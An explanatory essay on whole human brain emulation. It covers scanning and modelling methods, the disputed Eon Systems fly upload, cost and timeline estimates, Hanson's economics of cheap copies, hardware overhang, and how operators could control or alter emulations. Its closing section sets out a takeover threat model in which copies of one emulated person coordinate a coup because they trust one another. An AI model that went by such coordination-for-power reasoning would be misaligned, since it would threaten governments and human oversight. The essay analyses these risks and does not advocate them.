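# Risks from human brain emulation, and how easily an emulation could lose its autonomy

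## What a brain emulation is and how near one is

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer program reproduces the working of a particular person's brain well enough to think, learn and act as that person would. Nobody has built such a program for a human, or a complete one for any animal. The Oxford researchers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the idea a technical basis in a 2008 roadmap. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) wrote that he expected successful emulation to bring software intelligence, human skill that people could copy, new ethical problems and, depending on one's philosophy, immortality. He acknowledged that emulation might not be feasible even in theory.

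Any program as capable as a person would pose some of these dangers. Others arise only because an emulation is a copied human mind, with a past and interests of its own, running on a computer that somebody else may control.

### What sets it apart from other AI

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, keeps the 2008 roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches the outputs of its target by any means, while an emulation does so by carrying out the same internal chain of cause and effect, at some chosen level of biological detail.

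Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. It would write in the author's style and repeat the author's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the author's brain. Someone's emails and messages presumably do too, however closely a chatbot trained on them resembles the person.

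AI built from scratch, including today's language models, does not copy a brain. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay that accompanies the survey, Schons compares it to an aeroplane, which flies without feathers or flight muscles. Brain-inspired AI (older papers call it neuromorphic AI) borrows principles from neuroscience but does not copy anyone's memories. A partial emulation is closer to a full one. It is a program, or the knowledge needed to write one, that reproduces some of the brain's workings but not a whole person.

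Project names are a poor guide to what counts as a brain emulation. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Some of that imaging measures blood flow and oxygenation, and Zanichelli and colleagues point out that scans of this type cannot resolve individual neurons. The result may be scientifically useful, but it would be a simulation of no particular person's brain rather than an emulation.

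An emulation of a person would count as an artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a fairly modest sense. The term usually means an AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a human can. A good emulation would qualify because it is software and could do, or learn to do, whatever the original person could. It would start at human level, with the same gaps in knowledge as that person. An emulated violinist who knew no tax law, for example, would have to study it. The emulation would also start with human values, those of the person whose brain was scanned.

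### How one would make it

Scanning comes first, and scanning at the resolution an emulation needs destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick and image each section under an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces every neuron through the stack. People then check the tracing, because the software sometimes breaks one neuron into fragments or fuses two into one. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them. Checking has long been the expensive part. Schons puts the time needed at 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit-fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is bigger and has many more branches.

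Electron microscopes also produce grey pictures that show the shape of a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, but little of its chemistry, such as which transmitter it releases and which receptors are on the other side. Expansion microscopy partly solves this. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells it up to about twenty times its size. They can then trace the neurons with ordinary light microscopes and pick out particular proteins with fluorescent labels. Both methods produce enormous amounts of data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for a mouse brain and 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, over two thousand times as much, for a human one.

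A connectome shows how neurons are connected at one moment, so the next task is to find the rules by which they work and change. Neuroscience has had usable equations for decades for how a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds. The simplest treat a neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, while more detailed ones model the ion channels in its membrane. All of them have adjustable parameters, at least hundreds for a single neuron with a few synapses, which researchers set by recording what living neurons do. Such recordings are scarce, and no team has yet captured more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. The closest attempts cover about 80 percent of the brain of a larval zebrafish and about half the neurons of a worm. In mice, the record is roughly a million cells out of 70 million. Whole-brain recording in mammals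 will probably remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, so modellers would have to infer how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules, an approach that Schons himself regards as speculative.

Neurons and their connections also change with experience, over minutes to years. Much less is known about the rules governing these changes, called update rules. Studying how a synapse changes during learning would require imaging it repeatedly in a living animal, but the methods with enough resolution to map every synapse work only on dead tissue and capture a single moment. Recordings of activity last minutes or hours, at most a hundredth of the animal's life. Most whole-brain models therefore leave out the update rules. A human emulation built that way would be a frozen emulation, which could react but could not learn or form lasting memories. It would not be an AGI in the sense above,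 because it could not retain the new facts needed to learn a new job. If the update rules were included but slightly wrong, the emulation would gradually stop matching the person scanned.

The last step is to run the model and connect it to a robot, or to a simulated body in a simulated world. The program must turn neural activity into movement or speech, and turn light, sound and the body's hormones back into neural activity. The hardware is the part closer to ready, though a human-scale run would still fill a large data centre. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, the number in a human brain, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. According to Schons, the model ran at 1/120 of natural speed for about five minutes of brain time. The team had extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, at a resolution far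 too coarse to show a single cell, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the synapses it should have had. The simulation was a computing achievement, but nobody could learn from it how that author thinks.

### What autonomy means for an emulation

The need for a machine and a world puts an emulation in a position that no human being has ever been in. Somebody stores the file, keeps the computers on and decides what comes in through the senses. That party is the operator, whether it controls the computers lawfully or not. An emulation's autonomy is its own control over three things:

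- whether it runs, and in how many copies;
- what it perceives and whom it can reach;
- its own memories and motives.

Biological humans have some of this control by default. A jailer can cut a prisoner off from the world but cannot copy him or directly edit his memories. An emulation has no such built-in protection. It controls its copying, its memories and its contact with the world only if the operator allows it, or if law or engineering stops the operator from taking that control away.

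An emulation can lose one part of its autonomy and keep the others. It might run as a single copy and have friends and a full working life, but have had its loyalties rewritten before it first woke up. Another might have an unaltered mind but spend a subjective year in an empty room. A frozen emulation lacks full control over its memories from the start, whatever the operator intends, because it cannot form new ones.

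### Worms, flies and a piece of mouse

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a connectome for it since 1986 and now have about ten. Models of the worm reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body, but no faithful emulation exists yet, as sceptics often point out. Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. Its head swings as it crawls and its body twists into shapes that no current algorithm can follow, so the best recordings capture half the neurons of an immobilised worm and less than a third of those in a freely moving one. That is a fair explanation of the delay, but it also means that having a wiring diagram for nearly forty years did not make up for missing data on what the neurons do.

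Work on the fruit fly has gone further. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium completed a connectome of an adult female's brain, with 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model the same year. When they fed artificial sugar signals into the taste neurons, the firing that spread through the wiring matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This was a striking result for a model that combined the wiring with a very crude model of the neuron. But most of the virtual brain was silent during the test, and the model did not fly, court or learn.

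In September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a larger map, covering the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. The map contains 166,700 neurons, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, and Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, describe it as the largest brain map so far. The nerve cord is an important addition because it contains the circuits that turn a command such as "walk" into the movement of six legs.

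Within days, hobbyists had connected a simulation of the new map to the video game *Doom*. They chose which neurons would receive the screen image and which would count as "turn" or "shoot", and one of them used two dopamine cells to signal damage. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* cautions that this is not a digital fly playing a game, since the developers designed the link between cells and commands. The episode illustrates the second part of the definition of autonomy, because whoever runs a nervous system on a computer decides what it senses and what its activity causes.

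Maps of mammal brains cover only fragments. The MICrONS project's 2025 reconstruction covers a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses detected by software. That is nearly as many neurons as in a whole fly brain, but in only 0.2 percent of a mouse brain, and people have checked only a small fraction of them. A similar block of human cortex contains about 16,000 identified cells, of which people have fully checked 104. Simulations can be much larger than maps because they can fill in the wiring from statistics. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reports a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, run on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Its builders used the Allen Institute's databases of cell types and connections, so it represents mouse cortex in general rather than the cortex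 of an individual mouse.

### The fly in a virtual body

The best-known claim of recent years came from Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco. On 8 March 2026 its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026) he claimed "91% behavior accuracy". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), published two days later, does not give that figure, and its claims are much more cautious.

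Eon, where Shiu now works, joined his brain model to an existing simulated fly body with 87 joints. The two run in a loop of 15-millisecond turns. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar or dust landing on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons. Activity then spreads through the 140,000 model neurons. The program reads a few "descending" neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain to the body: one for forward speed, two for steering, and others for grooming and feeding. Controllers in the body model, already trained to imitate a fly's movements, carry out the command, and the movement changes what the sensory neurons receive next. In the video, the fly finds food, stops to groom itself, walks on and eats.

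Eon itself lists the demonstration's shortcomings. A real fly has over a thousand descending neurons, and the demonstration uses a handful. Staff set the link between neural activity and movement partly by hand. The visual system lights up on screen but hardly affects behaviour, so Eon calls it "decorative". Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. In the field's terms, the brain model is frozen and at best a partial emulation.

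Critics pointed to a more basic problem. The body model already has routines for walking and grooming, so almost anything that triggers the right routine at the right time will look like a fly. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests that replacing the connectome with a three-line script (if dust, groom; if sugar, feed; otherwise walk) would produce much the same video. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network attached to that body in this way might produce a walking fly.

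Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, and her team showed that a walking fly proves little. They attached a model of a worm's 302 neurons to a fly body and trained a network between the two with reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for success. The fly walked even though its brain was modeled on a worm's. The scientists who reviewed the team's paper, *The digital sphinx*, for the journal *eLife* supported its challenge to claims about uploading, but said the experiment needed more controls. One asked for obvious ones, such as shuffling the connectome or replacing it with a random network. Another noted that a crawling worm's circuits produce their own rhythms, so the worm's wiring may have contributed to the walking. The experiment also doesn't exactly match Eon's setup. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, while Eon's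 own account describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand.

The demonstration shows that engineers can connect a connectome model to a body in a closed loop. It will remain unclear whether the connectome produced the fly's behavior until someone runs the same fly with scrambled wiring. Shiu's 2024 model is still better evidence that wiring carries information about function, because researchers could compare it with real neural activity. Shiu told The Transmitter that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer "digital twin" or "embodied model". Carboncopies, which wants brain emulation to succeed, also objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. Eon has since turned to the mouse, according to Gizmodo.

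### Costs and dates

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a full mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Human proofreading would add $7–21 billion. Schons, who reports these figures, found brain emulation absurd when he first read them, but has since changed his mind for three reasons: expansion microscopy; protein "barcodes" from the non-profit E11 Bio, which give each neuron its own colour; and PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research that cuts human proofreading about 80-fold. His estimates for mouse and human emulations are conditional on first emulating a much smaller brain, such as a fly's or a larval fish's.

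| Goal | Source | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse connectome | Wellcome Trust, 2023 | $7–21 billion, mostly proofreading | up to 17 years |
| Mouse connectome | Schons | about $100 million | about 5 years |
| Emulation of a fly or larval fish | Schons | about $100 million | 3 to 8 years |
| Mouse emulation | Schons | about $1 billion, perhaps ten times more | 2030s, perhaps ten years later |
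| Human emulation | Schons | tens of billions, perhaps ten times more | late 2040s, perhaps 20 to 50 years later |

These figures are one informed person's guesses, made after about 3,500 hours of research with colleagues and talks with more than 50 researchers, and he calls those for the mouse and human optimistic. They are not fully consistent. Elsewhere in the essay, he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and scales that up a thousandfold to get about $100 billion for the first human connectome alone. That is more than his central estimate of tens of billions for the whole human emulation. The lower figure requires prices to keep falling. To map a human brain for a billion dollars, the cost per neuron would have to drop to one cent, and proofreading a single rodent neuron still costs about $1,000.

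The model in the human row would also fall short of emulating a particular person. Schons expects the first models to pool data from many brains and so to be generic, with nobody's memories or personality. He calls copying an individual "yet another step up the speculation ladder". That step, which has no projected date, is the one that matters for nearly every risk specific to emulations.

An older forecast took a more mechanical route. Sandberg's paper of 2014 supposes that emulation needs three things: affordable computing power, a scanner good enough for a human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Each gets a random arrival date from a probability distribution, and emulation arrives with the last of them:

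$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}})$$

Sandberg drew 100,000 such scenarios. In a fifth of them, computers never became good enough. In the scenarios where emulation arrived, the median year was 2064, with a quarter of arrivals before 2053, a quarter after 2080, and only 2.4 percent before 2040. With another set of historical data on computing, the median moved only to 2059, but the share of scenarios in which computers fell short rose to about half. He warned readers to treat these results with great caution because the inputs were largely his own guesses.

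The most dated part of the model is probably its estimate of the bottleneck. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of his scenarios, and neuroscience in 35 percent. Schons sees a lack of data about neurons as the main obstacle today. If that is right, the scenarios limited by neuroscience deserve more weight than they had in 2014. In those scenarios, a breakthrough can come suddenly after years without progress visible to outsiders, when there are already plenty of computers to run emulations.

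### Why other AI will probably come first

Forecasts for AGI differ by decades. In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and practised forecasters in spring 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

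Those last two dates coincide with Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation, so the dates alone don't show which would come first. But the forecasts are for different things. The institute's is for an AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a test that any single person, emulated or not, would fail. On the same experts' view, an AI as versatile as one emulated human should arrive before 2050. Schons's date is for a generic brain and assumes everything goes well, and his error bars extend almost entirely towards later dates.

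Brain emulation is also a smaller field than AI. Zanichelli and colleagues think that fewer than 500 people in the world work on it directly. AI built from scratch needs no scan, and its developers can test an idea in software. Lab work slows emulation, because researchers must keep animals alive and fix, stain and image tissue, and they may learn only afterwards that a molecule they didn't label was important. Better AI will speed up the tracing and the modelling, but Schons doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. He first took up brain emulation in the hope of making advanced AI safer, and says the pace of AI has made him less sure of that plan. If AI accelerates neuroscience far more than he expects, emulation could come decades sooner, but strong AI would already exist by then.

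This is why most people who compare the two expect other AI first, and that order changes the risks from emulation. By the time the first person was emulated, AI systems would probably already be doing much of the work of scientists, perhaps including the reconstruction of the scan. People could use AI to copy, study or alter an emulation, or to protect one. Large data centres built for other purposes would already be available. The main exception is if AI built from scratch stalls, or governments hold it back for decades, while neuroscience continues. An emulation might then be the first AGI of any sort, and what it could do with its speed and its copies would matter much more.

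## How copying and speed could give emulations the reach of an AGI

One emulated person on one computer could do about as much damage as one person with an internet connection. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* gives two reasons emulations might become far more powerful than that: they may think much faster than biological humans, and people may be able to copy them repeatedly. Emulations would share both advantages with other AI software, and companies already run many copies of the same language model at once. But each copy of an emulation would be a person who could do almost any human work and would have a person's reasons for agreeing to it or refusing.

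### From one worker to a workforce

Suppose a firm runs an emulation of an engineer and wants her to learn a job that takes three years to master, such as keeping a chip factory going. At five times natural speed, she finishes in a little over seven months. The firm then saves the file and starts a thousand copies, each of whom remembers the training. To get a thousand biological workers with the same skills, it would have to train each of them for three years.

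In *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, a 2012 talk that applied standard economics to emulation, the economist Robin Hanson drew his largest conclusions from this step. Factories today can make machines much faster than anyone can produce skilled people, and a worker with twice as many machines isn't twice as productive.

The copies can work in parallel. Hanson describes a developer who designs the main parts of a large program, splits into one copy for each part, and splits again for the smaller parts. As the pieces pass their tests, most of the copies end, until one person remains who has in a sense written the whole program. In another of his examples, a plumber splits into a thousand copies every morning. Each copy does a single two-hour job, and then all but one end, so the survivor remembers a life of two-hour working days.

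Speed helps with work that is harder to divide, and Hanson's example is management. In a firm of 341 people where every boss has four subordinates, the top three layers contain 21 managers, who spend most of their time in meetings. One emulation running 21 times as fast as everyone else could do all 21 jobs and would have far fewer people to meet.

Some work gains little from copying or speed. A thousand copies of one engineer share her blind spots. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) expected large families of copies to do better in standardised trades such as contract law than in those that depend on creativity. A fast emulation still has to wait for concrete to set or cells to divide. Hanson also expected the first emulations to gain little from great speed, since their colleagues and machinery would still move at a human pace.

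The last step is to reinvest. If a copy earns more than it costs to run, its owner can put the surplus towards hardware for another copy, who needs no childhood and no schooling. To keep the sum simple, assume that the whole surplus goes into hardware and that wages and prices hold still. The number of copies then doubles in a time

$$T_{\text{double}} = \ln 2 \times \frac{K}{w - c}$$

where $K$ is the price of the hardware for one copy, $w$ is what the copy earns in an hour and $c$ is what it costs to run for an hour. Extra speed does not shorten this time if its cost rises in proportion, because a copy that runs five times as fast then earns five times as much on five times as much hardware. If $c$ is larger than $w$, every copy loses money, and nobody who needs a profit will make more of them.

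### What it would do to wages

In Hanson's 1994 essay, somebody offers to pay for a copy of an emulated contract lawyer. The original keeps her job, her spouse and her possessions, and the copy starts with only her skills. If the lawyer thinks such a life would still be worth living, she agrees. She may agree even if the copy has to start in debt, since it can repay the price of its computer out of its wages.

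She will keep agreeing until wages for contract lawyers have dropped to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. Even if most other lawyers refuse to work for so little, copies of the few who are willing can fill the whole market. Many lawyers then lose their jobs, although more lawyers are working than before. The same can happen in trades that no emulation has learned yet, because lenders will finance copies to learn any trade whose pay covers the cost of training.

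Lenders also look for borrowers who are capable, want little and don't mind copying themselves, so the emulated population soon consists mostly of people who value life even when it is hard or short. With each round, the wage falls closer to the cost of running a copy. This part of the argument is specific to emulations, because nobody has to persuade a language model that a copy of it would have a life worth living. AI built from scratch could undercut human workers without needing such agreement.

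Biological workers would have to compete with these wages while still paying for food and rent. In his 2012 talk, Hanson said that the economy, which now doubles about every 15 years, could double every month or week, and that human wages would fall to the cost of the competing machines. People could no longer earn a living by working. Owners of land, shares or other property would do very well, because their property would grow in value with the economy. Hanson compared them to today's retirees, who produce little but keep their property because robbing them would threaten the rules that everyone else relies on.

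That mainly reassures people with property, since someone with no savings will still have none after any number of doublings. Hanson recognized this problem and advised people to spread their assets in advance. He also wanted governments to tax emulations and compensate the people who lose out, instead of banning copies, though he conceded that political systems have often failed to reach such bargains.

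In *The Age of Em*, his later book on the subject, Hanson suggests that the world economy may double every few weeks. By the formula above, for copies to double every week out of their own earnings, each would have to earn back the price of its hardware in about ten days. Even if a copy worked around the clock at $200 an hour, a senior professional's rate, and paid nothing for electricity, its computer would have to cost less than $50,000. If copies doubled every month instead, the computer could cost about $200,000. Since wages are expected to fall during this growth, hardware would have to get cheaper at least as fast.

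Hanson puts the odds that his scenario is completely accurate below one in a thousand, Andy Fitch notes in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, an interview with him. Hanson also assumes light regulation and emulations that nobody can yet merge or take apart. His fellow economist Bryan Caplan complained in Econlib (2016) that even granting the technology, the book's reasoning "simply isn't very rigorous". The wage argument needs fewer assumptions than the rest of the book, but it does require cheap copies.

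### How much hardware one copy needs

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, and sustained about 24 quadrillion operations a second, about one percent of the nodes' theoretical peak.

Brain simulations make poor use of such machines because of the way neurons communicate. Most neurons are silent at any given moment, but one that fires has to send signals to thousands of others scattered across the machine. The average message in this simulation was 357 bytes long, and the team estimated that messages of that size would use about 4 percent of a network link's capacity. This fits the view of Zanichelli and colleagues that memory and the connections between chips, rather than processing power, now limit simulations of mammalian brains.

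Feng and colleagues saved computer memory by using a program that can regenerate synapses by a fixed rule when it needs them, instead of storing them. This works because the team, like the one at Fudan, used MRI scans, so the program has to fill in the synapses anyway. The technique would probably not work for a copied person, because a person's memories presumably depend on the particular synapses formed over a lifetime, and an emulation would have to store those.

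A 2026 memo on whether emulation could make the arrival of AGI safer converts such requirements into H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The calculation starts from a fairly detailed neuron model that needs $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ operations a second at natural speed, 98 percent of them for synapses, and roughly doubles this to allow for learning. Updating a synapse only when a signal reaches it removes most of that work, and with less precise numbers as well, about 5,000 H100-equivalents could do the arithmetic. But the state of all the synapses fills several petabytes (millions of gigabytes), and one H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the memo's central estimate is 20,000 H100-equivalents for one emulation, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000. At $2 per chip per hour, one emulation costs $40,000 an hour.

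These figures are rough, as the memo acknowledges. Its author worked with an AI model, which wrote most of the appendices that derive the hardware estimate. The central figure assumes that the program can drop many of the weakest synapses without harm, which nobody has tested on a detailed brain simulation. If the program had to update every synapse at every step, one emulation would need 400,000 to a million chips.

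Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, reached a much lower estimate by asking how much computation would be enough to perform any task that the brain can perform, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to an estimate based on counting the brain's signals. Between $10^{13}$ and $10^{15}$ signals cross synapses every second, and modelling each of them might take 1 to 100 operations. With some allowance for the neurons themselves, this gives a range from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ operations a second. He thought it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ would be enough, and saw a less than 10 percent chance that more than $10^{21}$ would be needed. An H100 can do about $6.7 \times 10^{13}$ operations a second of the kind that brain simulation uses, so $10^{15}$ would take about 15 chips.

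Carlsmith set memory aside and did not require the software to resemble a brain internally, but both matter for an emulation. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes in total, or about a tenth of a bit for each of 100 trillion synapses, which is too little to store a person. Storing even one byte per synapse would take 1,250 H100s, and one byte is not enough to record both a synapse's strength and which neuron it leads to.

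H100s are an expensive way to buy memory, however. Each LineShine node has 576 gigabytes, most of it of a slower kind, and fewer than 200 nodes could hold those 100 trillion bytes. Most synapses are idle at any moment, so slower memory might be fast enough for much of the brain. A computer designed for emulations could therefore cost much less than one built from H100s.

### A thousand copies of one engineer

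The memo uses a forecast that puts the world's stock of AI chips at about 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. The table compares three estimates of the hardware each copy needs with the 2026 figure. The left column uses the memo's central estimate, the middle one allows one byte per synapse, and the right one counts only the arithmetic in Carlsmith's central estimate.

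| | 20,000 chips a copy | 1,250 chips a copy | 15 chips a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent for one copy | $40,000 an hour | $2,500 an hour | $30 an hour |
| Chips for a thousand copies | 20 million | 1.25 million | 15,000 |
| Share of the world's stock | half | about 3 percent | 0.04 percent |
| Copies that 1 percent of the stock could run | 20 | 320 | about 27,000 |

At 20,000 chips a copy, the thousand engineers would need half the world's AI hardware and cost about $350 billion a year. No firm could assemble that much hardware unnoticed, and few governments could pay for it. At 15 chips a copy, the engineers would fit into part of one data centre and cost roughly $260 million a year, which a large company or a mid-sized state could afford.

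The left and right columns differ by a factor of about 1,300. Different assumptions about how much detail a model neuron needs account for a factor of roughly 300, and memory accounts for the remaining factor of four. Zanichelli and colleagues call the necessary level of biological detail a central, unresolved question, so nobody can yet say which column is closer to the truth.

The size of the threat depends on how many copies can run and how fast. Twenty copies running at five times natural speed would do the work of about a hundred people, which would be useful to an employer but wouldn't endanger a country. If 27,000 copies of a skilled and determined person acted together, governments would have to take them seriously.

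Hanson's economic argument also depends on costs close to those in the right column. An emulated engineer who earns $200 an hour easily covers a rent of $30, and her owner can reinvest the difference. At the memo's figure, she would earn $1,000 an hour even at five times natural speed, but her rent would be $40,000, so she would be no competition for biological engineers. In the $30 case, competition could push biological engineers' pay from $200 an hour towards $30, which many people could still live on, and then lower as chip prices fall.

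### Limits on speed

Hanson assumed in 2012 that the cost of an emulation would rise in proportion to its speed, up to about ten million times natural speed. On today's chips, that limit is much lower. A detailed simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and the chips have to exchange signals while it runs. At $N$ times natural speed, each step has to finish within $100/N$ microseconds of real time.

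With 20,000 chips, each chip holds about 4.3 million neurons, and updating them takes around 11 microseconds. At five times natural speed, a step lasts 20 microseconds, which leaves about nine for synapses and messages. At ten times, a step lasts 10 microseconds, which is too short even to update the neurons. This is why the memo puts the practical maximum at about five times natural speed. An operator could go somewhat faster by spreading the neurons over more chips, at a higher cost per copy, but this would not reduce the time a signal takes to travel between chips. At a hundred times natural speed, a step would last one microsecond, which is less than the 1.07 microseconds that Feng and colleagues give for a single hop across LineShine's network.

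The network may slow emulations less than one would expect from these numbers. Signals in a real brain take time to travel along nerve fibres, and in the simulation by Feng and colleagues the average message was due 76 steps after it was sent. Their program uses this delay to send messages early, while the processors are doing other work. But some messages were due at the next step, and those would still hold up a fast emulation.

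At five times natural speed, an emulated person would do a year's thinking in 73 days. That would help a negotiator or a designer a good deal, but it falls well short of the speed of a manager who runs 21 times as fast as her staff. Hanson's upper limit of ten million times natural speed would need a different kind of machine, because each step of the simulation would last ten trillionths of a second, in which light travels three millimetres. His 1994 essay imagined nanomechanical computers, which nobody can build yet. On anything like present hardware, an operator who wanted more work from an emulation would mostly have to run more copies.

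### Hardware overhang and the case for going early

The number of copies that could run when emulation first works depends on how much suitable hardware already exists. A large stock of such hardware is called a hardware overhang. In his 2014 model, Sandberg measured the overhang as the number of emulations a million dollars would pay for when emulation first became possible. He chose a million because an emulation at about that price would begin to compete with human workers.

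In Sandberg's scenarios where hardware was the last obstacle, a million dollars paid for at most one emulation and sometimes only a thousandth of one. These scenarios also came with plenty of warning, since researchers would already have emulated small animals and would be waiting for computers big enough for a human. Where scanning or neuroscience came last, a million dollars typically paid for fewer than a thousand emulations, but in extreme cases it paid for billions or far more. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take these extreme cases, which arise when the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after computing has been getting cheaper for decades.

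This underlies an argument that emulation would be safer if it came sooner. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that slower processors would make the technology's impact more gradual. The first emulations would be few and slow, so laws and labour markets could adjust as their numbers grew. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people would then be among the first emulations. Their overall judgement depends heavily on whether attackers can easily steal computing time.

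Hanson made a similar case in 1994. If governments delayed emulation, computers would keep getting cheaper, and the first few dozen people scanned could fill almost every job with fast, experienced copies before anyone else had a chance. He thought a delay would make the change more sudden and unequal, and increase the risk of military and social instability.

Since Eckersley and Sandberg submitted their paper in 2013, AI companies have built much of the hardware that an early start was supposed to get ahead of. The 40 million H100-equivalents forecast for the end of 2026 amount to several thousand Fugakus, the billion-dollar supercomputer that Carlsmith's 2020 report uses as an example of a very large machine. If an emulation needed only 15 chips, this stock could run about 2.7 million copies, and it would already be too late for a gradual start. If it needed 20,000, the stock could run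 only 2,000 copies, so the start would still be gradual, but on the same forecast the limit would rise to 5,000 within a year.

The overhang would probably still be smaller if emulation arrived in 2045 rather than 2060. But this is now much less useful as advice, because emulation researchers cannot slow the building of data centres and lack the neuroscience to outpace it. An earlier arrival would also leave less time to write laws and secure computers.

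An overhang of chips is also less dangerous when the chips are already in use. AI companies use theirs to train and run their own models, so anyone who wanted the chips for emulations would have to outbid them. But if governments halted advanced AI, demand for the chips could collapse, and emulations would become much cheaper to run just as their main competitor disappeared.

### The objection from cheaper AI

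Most of the danger described so far depends on people wanting emulations in large numbers. The main objection is that people wouldn't want that many, because other AI would do the same work for far less money. By the memo's figures, the 20,000 chips that run one emulated person could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading language model. Even at five times natural speed, an hour of the emulation's work would cost $8,000, or 40 times a senior professional's hourly fee. A language model can draft a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while the emulation would need several hours at $40,000 each.

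Better hardware helps the emulation less than one might expect. Carlsmith's low figure applies to any software that can do what a brain does, so if 15 chips are enough for human-level work, they may also be enough for AI built from scratch. Such an AI would also not need to simulate the parts of the brain that control breathing and posture.

Engineers might reduce the computing power needed by training a smaller network to imitate the emulation, a method called distillation. The smaller network might capture a person's behaviour over the next few seconds. Capturing how her beliefs and plans develop over years would be much harder, and might require running the full emulation for years to produce the training data. The smaller network would also be a simulation of her rather than an emulation.

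The objection looks right for ordinary labour. By the time anyone could copy an emulated engineer, other AI would probably have already driven down the price of her work, so a thousand copies of her would add little to unemployment or to the danger. The scenario in Hanson's 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First" requires emulations to arrive before other AI and to be cheap. A long halt to other AI could let emulations arrive first and, by freeing chips, help make them cheap.

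High costs offer much less protection when an operator wants to emulate a particular person. At $40,000 an hour, running one emulation all year would cost about $350 million. An intelligence service might pay that to question a copy of a foreign weapons designer, and a ruler might pay it to stay in office after his death. A thief who ran a copy on stolen computers would not have to pay for computing. A high price also doesn't protect the emulation itself, since an operator needs only one copy to hold a person captive.

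## How groups of copies could take power

Emulations may be too expensive to run for most jobs, but taking power requires far fewer of them than replacing a workforce. A few hundred people in the right posts can run a government or overthrow one. Human conspirators often fail because they can't rely on one another. Someone loses his nerve or reports the others to the police. A copy group, which consists of emulations that descend from one scan and share its memories up to the moment of copying, may have less of this trouble than any human group has had.

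### Why copies might trust one another

An emulated colonel planning a coup could make 50 copies of herself to carry it out. The copies would all remember the same career and grievances, and she would have settled on the plan before copying herself. She wouldn't need to recruit anyone, which is when many human plots leak. Each copy could guess how another would respond to a bribe or a threat by asking how she would respond herself. If one copy died in the attempt, the others could still pursue everything she cared about.

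In *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that emulations will trust their "clans" (all the copies of one original) more than people today trust their families or an identical twin. Twins share their genes and usually a childhood, but copies also share a past in which they made decisions as one person.

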